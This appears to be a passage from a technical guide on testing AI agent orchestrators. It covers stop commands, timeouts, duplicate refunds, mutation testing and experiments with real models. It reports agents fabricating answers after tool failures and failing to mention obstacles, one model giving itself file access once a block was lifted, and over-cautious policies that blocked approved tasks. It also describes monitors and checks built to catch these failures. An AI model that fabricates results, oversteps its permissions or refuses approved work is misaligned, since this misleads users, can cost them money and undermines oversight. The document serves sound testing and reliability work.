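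Li used scripted agents to check how different ways of recovering fare in these cases. The first three rows below follow from those checks, and the last is the invented agent's rule. The numbers are refunds in the ledger once every request has finished:

| Response to the timeout | The request never arrived | The reply got lost | The request is still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the refund | 1 | 2 | 2 |
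| Look for the refund, and repeat it if it is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeat with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and ask a person | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking for an existing refund before retrying works when the refund is already visible. It fails when the original request is delayed, because the lookup finds nothing, the agent pays again, and then the original request goes through. In Li's experiment, the six frontier models repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply to a timed-out request was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

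Waiting before the lookup helps only if somebody knows how long a request can take. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of Li's runs, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%. The refund agent has 60 seconds for the whole run, so it can't wait out even the 90-second delay.

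Handing the case to a person leaves the customer without a refund if the request never arrived, which is the price of the rule. There is some evidence that it's worth paying. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, Li's frontier models asked the human operator in 87% of runs with a fault that had left an action done or still on its way. Across the models, such actions were duplicated less often (13%) than comparable ones that the agent could look up (28% to 31%). But the simulated operator always knew the truth. A real person who checks the account immediately can miss a delayed refund just as the agent does, so the message needs to warn against this:

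"We could not confirm the $30 refund for order 1182. Ask the payment provider before sending it again."

This is true in all three cases. "The refund failed" would be false in two of them.

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and carry out the operation only once. If the service accepted these keys, the specification could allow retries, and the correct result would be two refund calls and one ledger entry. The expected call count would therefore change, but the ledger check would stay the same.

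The fake would then have to implement keys, and the test should confirm that the orchestrator reuses them. In Li's runs with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key repeated the action, but both retries with a new key did. Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours. After that, it says not to retry an unresolved request with either the old key or a new one until someone has established what happened.

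### A stop with an email in the queue

In the stop test, the planner's second reply contains two calls, `issue_refund` and then `send_email`. A gate keeps the refund call from finishing until the orchestrator has accepted the stop command.

The refund was already in progress at the time of the stop, so the ledger should show it, but the email hadn't started and should never be sent. An orchestrator that checks for a stop only between steps will send the email anyway, because both calls belong to the same step.

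Khan found a related fault in approval gates, which pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five frameworks with such gates (counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately), another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 independent actions that shared a super-step with the gate took effect during the pause, and none of the 331 scheduled for later super-steps did. An email in the planner's next reply would therefore be a much weaker test than one in the same reply.

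The test can expect zero emails only if the calls run in order. If the orchestrator ran them in parallel, the email could go out before the stop arrived, and no stop logic could recall it. A team that wants to guarantee zero emails has to run such calls in sequence.

The log should mark the refund as done, with its receipt, and the email as not run. The message has to cover both: "Stopped. The $30 refund for order 1182 went through, but we have not emailed the customer." A plain "Stopped" would probably lead someone to issue the refund again.

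### A planner that never replies

With a silent planner, the run should end at exactly 60 seconds on the fake clock. A check for "no later than 60" would also pass an orchestrator that stopped after 20 seconds.

This test needs timers added to the simple fake clock shown earlier, because nothing sleeps while the orchestrator waits for a reply. When nothing else can happen, the clock jumps to the next timer, which here is the deadline.

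In a useful variation, the planner answers twice and then stops responding. The third request starts at 4 seconds, and the run should still end at 60 seconds. If it ends at 64 seconds, the orchestrator is restarting the deadline with each request. In that case, a planner that took 59 seconds per reply could keep an 8-step run going for about eight minutes.

The planner's reply may also arrive late. Suppose it arrives at 75 seconds, after the run has ended, and requests a refund. The orchestrator must discard the reply, and the ledger must stay empty. The test has to deliver this reply itself, because a mock planner that never replies can't show whether the orchestrator discards late replies.

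### Catching stop logic that is too eager

An orchestrator that ends every run at the first tool error is useless for real work, yet it could pass all the tests so far if their checks were loose. When the lookup always fails, it ends the run as "tool failed" with no refund. Checking the number of lookups would catch the fault, because it makes 1 instead of 3, but a developer might decide that 1 is safer and change the expected number.

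That excuse doesn't work when the lookup fails once and then succeeds. The correct run makes 5 planner requests: the failed lookup, the successful one, the refund, the email and the final answer. The eager orchestrator stops after the first request, so the customer gets neither the refund nor the email. Like any recovery test, this one should also confirm that the fault fired.

This test also catches some less obvious mistakes. For example, an orchestrator might do all the work correctly but label the run "tool failed" because the run's history contains an error. A job queue that restarts failed runs could then pay the refund a second time.

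Each limit needs a test that comes close to it and still finishes:

| Case | Planner requests | Lookups | Refund calls | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup fails twice, then works | 6 | 3 | 1 | Giving up at the second failure |
| The task needs exactly 8 steps | 8 | 5 | 1 | A step limit that is one too low |
| The final answer arrives at 59 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 | Treating a slow model as a dead one |
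| The payment service refuses the first connection | 5 | 1 | 2 | Sending every refund error to a person |

All four runs should end as "finished" with one email and one refund of $30. In the last one, the connection never opened on the first attempt, so no money can have moved and the planner can safely try again. An orchestrator that sent every such error to a person would never pay twice, but staff would spend time on refunds the pipeline could have completed without them.

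Li's grading guards against the same kind of false success. A run passes only if every required action happened and none happened too often, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise pass by never duplicating an action. When the faulty request had never run, the agents completed 99% of the tasks and repeated an action in 0.6%, so their caution in other cases wasn't simply a refusal to act.

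### Stopping at every phase of a step

Stop commands are common enough to deserve more than one test. Joshi's incomplete counts from about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom include 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that completed.

A stop can arrive at any moment, and each phase of a step runs different code. Suppose the refund agent's run has three steps: a lookup, then the refund and email together, then the final answer. If the lookup has finished, the expected results are:

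| The stop arrives | Planner requests | Refunds | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second planner request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| While the planner writes its second reply | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After that reply, before the refund starts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| During the refund | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Between the refund and the email | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| During the email | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the third planner request | 2 | 1 | 1 |
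| While the planner writes the final answer | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every row should end as "stopped by user". An orchestrator that waits for other things needs more rows. Joshi also stops Crewroom while an approval request is open, during a slow add-on script and during a wait between retries. Someone may press "Allow" after the stop if the approval request is still on the screen, so the test should press it and check that nothing runs.

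A stop race occurs when the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. The orchestrator might check for a stop, find none, and prepare to start the refund. If the stop arrives in that gap, the orchestrator accepts it and then starts the refund anyway. Checking more often makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one part of the program run a protected piece of code at a time:

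```
def begin(name):
    with lock:
        if stopped.is_set():
            return False
        log.add("start", name)
        return True

def stop():
    with lock:
        stopped.set()
        log.add("stop")
```

The orchestrator calls `begin` before every tool call and planner request. If the stop takes the lock first, the refund never starts. If the refund takes the lock first, the log shows that the refund began before the stop, and the orchestrator has to treat it as work in progress. The lock doesn't cover the refund itself, so a person who presses stop doesn't have to wait for the payment service.

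The log needs sequence numbers because timestamps don't always show the order of events. Two events can fall in the same millisecond, and a test that counts the second as "after the stop" will sometimes fail when it shouldn't, a mistake Joshi lists among the corner cases. A fake clock makes this worse because it doesn't advance between waits, so the stop, the end of the refund and the start of the email may all be logged at 4.000 seconds. A counter that goes up by one with each log entry gives every event a unique position. All processes must share this counter, because separate counters wouldn't show which process's event came first.

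Tests that hold each event at a gate produce the same order every time, so repeating them adds little. Repetition helps where real threads run freely and the order can change. Joshi repeats two of the stop phases thirty times. If a race goes wrong in one run out of ten, the chance that thirty runs all miss it is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

If a race goes wrong in one run out of a hundred, the chance that 30 runs all pass is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With stand-ins and a fake clock, 300 runs take little time or money. A single failure among them is a reason to investigate, even if the next hundred runs pass. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

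The last race is between the stop and a normal finish. If the user presses stop just as the final answer arrives, either "finished" or "stopped by user" can be correct, depending on which event takes the lock first. The log should never hold two end reasons, and no message should contradict the recorded one. The function that records the ending should therefore take the same lock and do nothing if the log already holds an end reason. A free-running test can accept either reason, while two gated tests, one for each order, can each require the reason that matches their order.

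## Checking that the tests would notice broken stop logic

A suite of passing tests may be worth very little, because a test that can never fail also passes. The tester can check the suite by breaking the code on purpose. They make one small change to a copy of the orchestrator, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and run the whole suite. If a test fails, the suite can detect that mistake. If every test passes, the suite is probably missing a test. The tester then discards the copy and makes the next change in a fresh one.

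Programmers call this mutation testing, and each altered copy a mutant. The idea goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), in which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. There is some evidence from large companies' code that the method helps. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used the method wrote more tests. It also examined past high-priority faults and concluded that the method would have flagged a gap in the tests for the code changes that introduced them.

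### Five mistakes in the refund agent

Here are five planted mistakes, run against the six tests of the invented refund agent:

| Planted mistake | Test that fails | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step limit is off by one (`steps_left > 0` becomes `steps_left >= 0`) | The planner always looks up the order | 8 lookups, "step limit" | 9 lookups, "step limit" |
| The failure counter resets at every step | The lookup always fails | 3 lookups, "tool failed" | 8 lookups, "step limit" |
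| The orchestrator records a tool failure as "finished" | The lookup always fails | 3 lookups, "tool failed" | 3 lookups, "finished" |
| The orchestrator checks the stop flag only once per step | A stop arrives during the refund, with an email queued | No email, "stopped by user" | One email, "stopped by user" |
| A timed-out refund counts as an ordinary failure, so the planner retries it | The refund goes through, then times out | $30 refunded, "needs a person" | $60 refunded, "finished" |

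Each mistake makes only one of the six tests fail, so without that test it would go unnoticed. The tests also need to check both the call counts and the end reason, because the extra lookup and the late email show up only in the call counts, and the false "finished" shows up only in the end reason.

Two of the six tests, the silent planner and the lookup that fails once, catch none of the five mistakes, mainly because none of those mistakes affects the deadline or makes the agent give up too early. An orchestrator that quits at the first tool error fails the lookup test. Deleting the deadline makes the silent-planner test hang, because the fake clock has no timer left to jump to. The test then hits its real-clock timeout, which counts as catching the mistake.

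### Mistakes that survive

All six tests miss small variations on these mistakes, such as a failure counter that resets after every success or a deadline that restarts with each planner request. Only the longer variants of the lookup and silent-planner tests catch them. The planted mistakes show that these longer variants aren't duplicates, though they might look that way to someone trimming the suite.

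Some surviving mutants don't point to a missing test. For example, changing `steps_left > 0` to `steps_left != 0` has no effect, because the counter starts at 8 and falls by exactly one each time, so it always reaches zero. No test can catch such a change, which is called an equivalent mutant. Identifying every equivalent mutant is an undecidable problem (*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, 2026), so no program can do it and a person has to review the surviving mutants.

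Reading every surviving mutant is a lot of work in a large codebase. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) generated more than 15,000 mutants at Facebook, and over half survived a rigorous test suite. They showed mutants to 26 developers. All but two agreed that the mutant exposed a lack of testing in principle, but only about half would have added or changed a test. Stop logic is much smaller, perhaps a few hundred lines, and its tests run in milliseconds, so reading every survivor seems practical.

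Canedo (2026) points out in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* that people who pick the mistakes for checking their own tests tend to overlook the same cases they missed when writing them. Tools such as mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for JavaScript help by generating mistakes automatically. But they mostly alter operators, constants and single statements, and probably wouldn't move a stop check from before each tool call to before each step, so it makes sense to use both generated and hand-picked mistakes.

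Deletions deserve special attention because removing a restraint often causes no visible failure. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in the definitions of ten workflows in which several agents share a task. Because they used a real model, GPT-4.1 mini, they ran each test three times and took the majority result, for 29,601 runs in total. Three of their test suites imitated common testing habits. The best of these caught 72% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together, but only 56% of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden tool call. A fourth suite caught all the forbidden-call faults, but only because it was built with a test for every restriction.

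Deleting the refund agent's step limit changes nothing in five of the six tests, because those runs end for other reasons. Only the test with endless lookups fails, when the deadline ends the run after about 30 lookups.

### How Joshi tested a working orchestrator

Joshi applied the method to Crewroom. Joshi's suite compares each run with a recording of an earlier run, whereas most of the tests described so far use an expected result that somebody wrote down. The recording includes the requests, the events, the saved conversation and any errors, and the suite fails if a later run differs in any of them.

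The largest part of the suite is 150 fault scripts. Each lists the model provider's answers in order. An answer can be an error code, a stream that stalls after a few chunks, a connection that never responds, or a stop command from the user. Some scripts run on more than one provider format, which gives 187 runs. The suite also contains 40 situations that depend on timing and 65 ordinary scenarios, 41 of which run again through a pipe to a separate process.

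Before trusting the recordings, Joshi planted one-line mistakes in a throwaway copy of the program. The suite caught all six that the paper lists:

- The fault scripts caught a retry value changed from four to three, and a changed variable name.
- Three changes to the engine made 35, 8 and 16 of the timing situations fail.
- Swapping the order of two parallel results produced 20 failures across the whole suite.

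Joshi's six mutants are a small, hand-picked sample. Mechanical mutation suggests that tests of agent code in general are weaker. Xiong and colleagues mechanically mutated the model-dependent code of the ten open-source agents they studied, and the developers' tests caught 34% of the mutants on average. The rate ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 71% for Kimi Code.

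The whole suite reached all 62 exits of Crewroom's main function, the points where its loop ends or restarts. Joshi's probes showed that the fault scripts alone reached 61 and the ordinary scenarios only 16, so 46 exits would have gone untested without injected faults.

These figures come from one author and a private application. Joshi hasn't published the test code, and nobody outside the project has repeated the tests. The figures are decent evidence that one developer can cover every exit of a complicated loop, but they can't show how many mistakes such a test suite would miss.

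### What exit coverage leaves out

A test that reaches an exit shows only that the code ran. An orchestrator that records a tool failure as "finished" reaches the same exit as a correct one, so a test that doesn't check the end reason passes on both. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the tests ran but failed to catch an average of 26% of the mutants, and another 38% were in code that no test ran. Kimi Code's tests run 93% of the model-dependent lines but still missed 29% of the mutants.

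Exit coverage also can't reveal a missing exit, because it counts only the exits already in the code. The Bisheng loop, which kept calling a model for as long as the model requested searches, has no exit for a step limit or a deadline. Its only exit is for an ordinary text reply, so a single test with such a reply gives full exit coverage. Planted mistakes have the same weakness, because they can only break limits that exist. This is the main reason to write tests from the stop specification first and use exit coverage afterwards to look for gaps.

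Exit coverage also does not measure whether combinations of faults are tested, and the same exit can be right after one sequence of events and wrong after another. "Tool failed" is correct when three lookups fail at the start of a run, but not when they fail after a refund has timed out. A single test of the first case is enough to count the exit as covered. Covering all 62 exits is therefore a minimum, and the combinations that could cost money need their own tests.

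Better scores on planted mistakes don't guarantee that the tests will find real bugs, either. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator, HarnessTester, that raised the share of mutants caught in all ten agents. They then ran it on the functions containing 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, without revealing what was wrong. Its tests exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with 2 for existing generators, but missed the other 83% even though it had been given the right functions. HarnessTester also found 88 previously unknown bugs in recent versions of the agents, so a team with limited tests would probably still benefit from a similar tool.

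Recordings also preserve whatever the program did at the time, including its bugs. If somebody records the refund agent while it still retries timed-out refunds, the recording will contain two refunds and $60 as the correct result. The test will pass until a developer fixes the bug, and then it will fail.

Joshi checked one version of Crewroom against a checklist of 30 requirements and found that 14 didn't hold, even though the recorded suite passed on that version and reached every exit. The cut-off reply that Crewroom stored as complete accounts for two of the 14. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the suite, because the checklist covers much more than stopping, some failures involved real commands, and Joshi ran the check through a provider format that isn't Crewroom's main one. But a recording can only detect change, so a person should compare its end reasons, call counts and payments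 with the specification before accepting it.

### Tests that cannot fail

It is surprisingly easy to write a test that takes its expected value from the code it is supposed to judge:

```
check_halt(log, calls, "step limit",
           planner=STEP_LIMIT, lookup_order=STEP_LIMIT)
```

If the test uses the orchestrator's own `STEP_LIMIT` constant and somebody changes it from 8 to 9, the test will expect 9 and pass. It would still catch the change from `>` to `>=`, because the agent would make 9 lookups while the constant stayed at 8, so the test can seem sound even though it misses a wrong constant. The number 8 should come from the specification and appear in the test as a literal.

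Canedo measured the effect of this error in an air traffic simulator. One test checked the width of the racetrack-shaped loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land, and allowed a 6% deviation. A planted mistake cut the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% narrower. The test still passed because it used the simulator's own function to calculate the expected width from the same wrong speed. Basing the expected width on published speeds let the suite catch 8 more of that module's 46 mutants, with no change to the simulator. Canedo tested only one system, which was Canedo's own, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but tests of other systems can clearly miss mistakes in the same way if they take expected values from the code they check.

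A sound test can also stop detecting errors after a later change. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a test that compared a generated table with a handwritten one. When the developers deleted the handwritten table, the test began comparing the generator's output with itself, and 49 checks kept passing. The fix was to write every expected value by hand.

In other tests the check never runs. This one passes when the ledger is empty:

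```
for order, amount in bank.refunds:
    assert amount == 30
```

*ProgramBench* (2026) lists this pattern, a loop with no check on its length, as a warning sign of a weak test. More serious signs on the list include tests with no assertions, tests that check only for an exit code of 0, and tests that catch an exception and ignore it.

A check that something did not happen can pass for the wrong reason. "No email went out" is true if the stop worked, but also if the fake email tool is broken and could never have sent one. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build coding agents, handles this with positive controls. For the refund agent, the control would be the same script without the stop command, which must produce exactly one email. If it doesn't, the stop test's result is invalid. The planted mistake in the stop flag would also expose the broken email tool, because the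 stop test would still pass when it should fail.

### Tests that nobody runs

A test can't catch a fault if it never runs. Crewroom's engine can run directly or as a separate process that communicates through a pipe. Joshi had recorded the expected behaviour for both modes, but the default test command covered only the direct mode. In the separate-process mode, 32 recordings and six test files were failing, and nobody noticed because every check that did run was passing. The failures appeared only when Joshi ran every scenario in both modes.

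Joshi's remedy is to have the automated checks run every test and block any change that makes one fail. Comparing the number of tests in the files with the number that ran is an easy way to spot a missing group. A team can also plant a mistake in each operating mode and submit it as an ordinary change. For example, if the planted mistake is a step limit of 9 and the automated checks accept it, the test for that limit is either weak or not running.

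## Repeating the failures with a real model in charge

The tests of the refund agent all use planners with prewritten replies. When a tool fails in production, a real model decides what happens next. It may retry, switch to another tool, ask a person, give up or make up a result. The orchestrator's limits cap how long this lasts, but they don't affect whether the final answer is true. Suppose the invoice agent receives only three of the six lines on a purchase order, adds them up, and wrongly reports that invoice 4471 is $500 too high. It has used only three of its eight steps, and the log correctly records "finished".

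To find out how often this happens, the tester puts the real model back and keeps everything else the same, including the limits and the fault layer. The outcome now varies from run to run, so the test measures a rate.

The tools can probably stay mocked. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports a small pilot in which four OpenAI models were given the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. For one model, though, the two rates differed by almost 9 percentage points.

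### Four agents and nine faults

The experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used mostly real tools. Files had real access permissions, databases were SQLite files and shell commands ran as real processes, though the web server was a mock. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed. Three of the nine fault types (a timeout, a network error and a locked database) cleared on half of all retries. The other six, which included a denied permission, a missing file and a truncated result, never cleared.

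Each model attempted every task three times under each fault that suited it, with a limit of 20 steps. That made 525 runs per model and 2,100 in total. A separate model then compared each final answer with the known one:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

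The "honest failure" category includes runs that ended with no answer, so the label is generous. The "fabricated" label is a little harsh, because a weak model gives some wrong answers even when every tool works.

Claude Haiku got the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to its honesty. None of the four is among the strongest current models, but newer ones still have a related problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI tests for such problems before release, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an evaluation with a broken search tool.

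The type of fault also made a large difference. Truncated results led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate among the nine fault types. After a denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. The paper concludes that the fault matters more than the model, but in its analysis the fault explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. Most of the variation is unexplained, so a team can't predict its agent's fabrication rate from the fault type or the model and has to measure it.

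In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the fault never fired because the agent never made the call it targeted. Truncation fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. The percentages include all these runs. If every fabrication under truncation came from the 223 runs in which the result was damaged, the fabrication rate in those runs would be about 56%, so 38.3% may be well below the true rate.

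### Failures that look like success

Agents that retried a failing call more times were generally less likely to fabricate. Under persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. Some of the second group may have run out of steps, which counts as honest failure. When the result was truncated or malformed, there was no visible failure to retry. Agents repeated that call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault fired, and usually worked with what they had received.

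A follow-up experiment kept the tasks, the targeted tool and the timing the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of failure more cleanly. Its main analysis covers 688 questions about details of fictional company systems, such as an account's balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented an invented or corrupted value as real, or blamed the missing value on a policy or limitation that didn't exist.

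The model gave no dishonest answers when the result had the status "error", but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the value was "[REDACTED]". The mock tool's status field can therefore determine the outcome of the test, and a mock that raises an explicit exception for every fault will make almost any model look honest.

The two studies seem to disagree about truncation because they left the model with different data. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report, and it answered dishonestly in only 3.5% of cases. In the other experiment, enough rows survived to produce a plausible total. A useful truncation test should therefore leave enough data to produce a wrong answer.

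These results also suggest a repair that doesn't involve the model. Wherever ordinary code can recognise a bad result, such as a missing field or a redacted value, the orchestrator can turn it into an explicit error before passing it to the planner. Sethi and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it.

### Instructions, a status line and a monitor

Telling an agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value helps only a little. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, this instruction reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. When data was truncated, fabrication rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent that doesn't detect the missing rows can't report them.

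A more specific instruction worked much better for Sethi and colleagues. They required the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 to 6. The orchestrator can use this line to choose the end reason once the planner sends a reply with no tool call:

```
status, _, answer = reply.text.partition("\n")
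if status == "retrieval_status: OK":
    return end("finished", answer)
return end("tool failed", summary(messages))
```

A reply without the line also ends as "tool failed", because the model fabricated in nearly half of the replies that left it out. The code also discards the model's explanation of a failure, because some replies gave a false excuse after a correct "FAILED" line.

Every tool call in the experiment failed, so the results can't show how often the model would write "FAILED" after a good result. Anyone who adopts the status line should also run tasks where the tools work and count how many the status line causes to fail.

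The third approach, from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, is a monitor. A stronger model watches the run once an error has appeared and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates simple sums and averages. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

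The monitor adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's 11 steps. It helps least with truncation, where it is most needed, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated result contains no error to trigger the monitor, which never acted in 224 of the 324 truncation runs. The recalculation doesn't help either, because a sum computed from half the rows still matches when it is recalculated from the same half. Comparing the number of rows with an expected count would probably help more here than a second model.

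### Agents that should have paused

An agent can reach a correct answer by doing something it shouldn't. The experimenters normally blocked agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek's success rate on denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could now give itself access. The paper counts this as recovery, which is reasonable inside a test environment. But the invoice agent's specification requires it to ask a person after a denied permission, so giving itself access would be a serious failure even if its answer were correct.

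*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested whether agents pause when they should. An agent should pause if it lacks required information, can't verify something it depends on, or doesn't have approval for the action. The study uses 120 simulated scenarios of these kinds, set in personnel management and server administration. For example, a user asks for a bonus for "Sarah" when the company has two Sarahs. Another 24 scenarios supply what was missing, so the agent should go ahead.

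Seven models faced the scenarios in three set-ups: with no policy on pausing, with a policy in the instructions, and with checks in code before each tool call. The code confirmed that the required fields were present and that the system was in the expected state, and a separate model judged whether the user had approved the action. These are the results for four of the seven, with the share of risky scenarios blocked followed by the number of safe tasks completed out of 24:

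| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 | 83%, 1 | 90%, 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 22 | 63%, 20 | 88%, 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 | 76%, 2 | 90%, 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 11 | 82%, 15 | 91%, 22 |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o blocked many more risky actions but completed only one of the 24 tasks that the user had explicitly approved. In a suite with only risky scenarios, this would have looked like a clear improvement. The same problem arises with an orchestrator that quits at the first tool error, and the remedy is the same. Each test in which the invoice agent should refuse to pay needs a matching test, as similar as possible, in which it should pay.

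The checks in code did well for all seven models, but the exact figures need some care to interpret. Each safe task counts for about 4 percentage points, and the instructions for the "no policy" set-up told agents to "Proceed with requests efficiently. Do not delay", which is not neutral wording.

The study also doesn't count a refusal as a block if the agent refuses on its own without calling a tool. According to the paper, these refusals explain most of the risky scenarios that the checks seem to miss.

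### Whether the agent saw the evidence

When an agent repeats a false result, it is tempting to say that it ignored the evidence. He and colleagues argue that this is fair only if the evidence reached the agent before it first used the false information. Their false-success fault, in which an airline tool reports a change that never happened, shows how much this matters. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, which divide up as follows:

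| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 101 misled agents, 44 saw the evidence, but only 17 saw it in time. The other 84 relied on the report without having checked it. The overall rate of 72% accurately measures how often the false report spread, but agents disregarded evidence they had already seen in only 17 of 57 cases, or 30%.

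The two failures need different repairs. If the agent never looks at the reservation again, the orchestrator can look it up instead. If the agent looks but continues anyway, the team needs a check that blocks the claim, or a different model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked again in 30 runs and relied on the false report every time, while GPT-5.6 Luna looked in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled once.

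Small details of the tool's interface also affected whether agents checked the reservation. Removing a cue to read it again reduced the number of runs in which agents did so from 61 to 18 out of 115, and increased the number in which they relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. A mock tool should therefore copy the real tool's wording closely, including any hints, or the test will measure a different behavior.

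The same reasoning applies to the truncated results in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The 38.3% rate measures how often a false answer reached the user, not how often the agent overlooked a sign that rows were missing. There must have been some signs, because fabrication under truncation rose to 52% when the experimenters stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted.

The timing of the evidence also affected whether agents still stood by the false report at the end of a run. Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence early and relied on the report anyway, 14 still stood by it at the end, while 26 of the 27 that saw the evidence late had dropped the claim. A test that grades only the last message would pass most of the agents that saw the evidence late, although each had already given the user false information or acted on it. The test also needs to check the ledger, because a payment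 isn't undone when the agent drops the claim.

### Repeated runs and reworded requests

An agent that handles a fault correctly once may not do so the next time. *ReliabilityBench* therefore counts a task as reliable only if every repeat succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, two in a row succeed with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and eight in a row with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

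The benchmark also rewords the tasks and injects faults into simulated tools. The 1,280 runs used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking the cheapest flight. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the tasks were reworded with synonyms, a different order, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Real users often write like this, so a test of the invoice agent should include requests like "4471 came in, pay it if the order's right, actually check the date too".

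The findings on individual faults are weaker. In 80 runs per fault, agents succeeded least often under rate limits (75 runs, or 93.75%) and most often under timeouts (79 runs, or 98.75%). A difference of four runs could easily be chance. The proposed explanation is plausible, since some agents abandoned the task when told to wait. That behavior is another reason to let the orchestrator do the waiting.

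### Grading the answers

Most teams with hundreds of runs to grade will use a language model as a judge, and the question they give it can greatly affect how often judges agree. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges sorted 216 runs into behaviors such as "retry loop" or "drift" and agreed on 67% of them. When they instead compared each final answer with the known truth and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%.

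Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges choosing among three outcomes might agree about 33% of the time by chance, so the kappa is (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.91. The kappa for the behavior labels was only 0.58. These labels can help a developer understand a failure, but they are too unstable to use for deciding whether a new version is better.

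Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gurram had three people label 100 runs, and they agreed closely (κ = 0.88). But they had only a description of each task to go by, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature in the answer was the one the tool had returned. Gurram also built a program that recomputed the tool results and checked the answers against them. Its grades differed from the human majority on 18 runs. The recomputed results supported the program's grade in 16 of these and the human grade in none, and the other two were unclear.

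The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when graded by a simple text match and 5.6% when graded by the program. It called no tool in 94% of those runs, but its answers contained the right city or event name, which was enough to pass the text match.

The harness was part of the cause. The model often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. In a related experiment, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs where no tool call was executed. This fault in the stop logic looks like dishonesty in the model. A scripted planner can test for it by returning a tool request and a final answer in a single reply.

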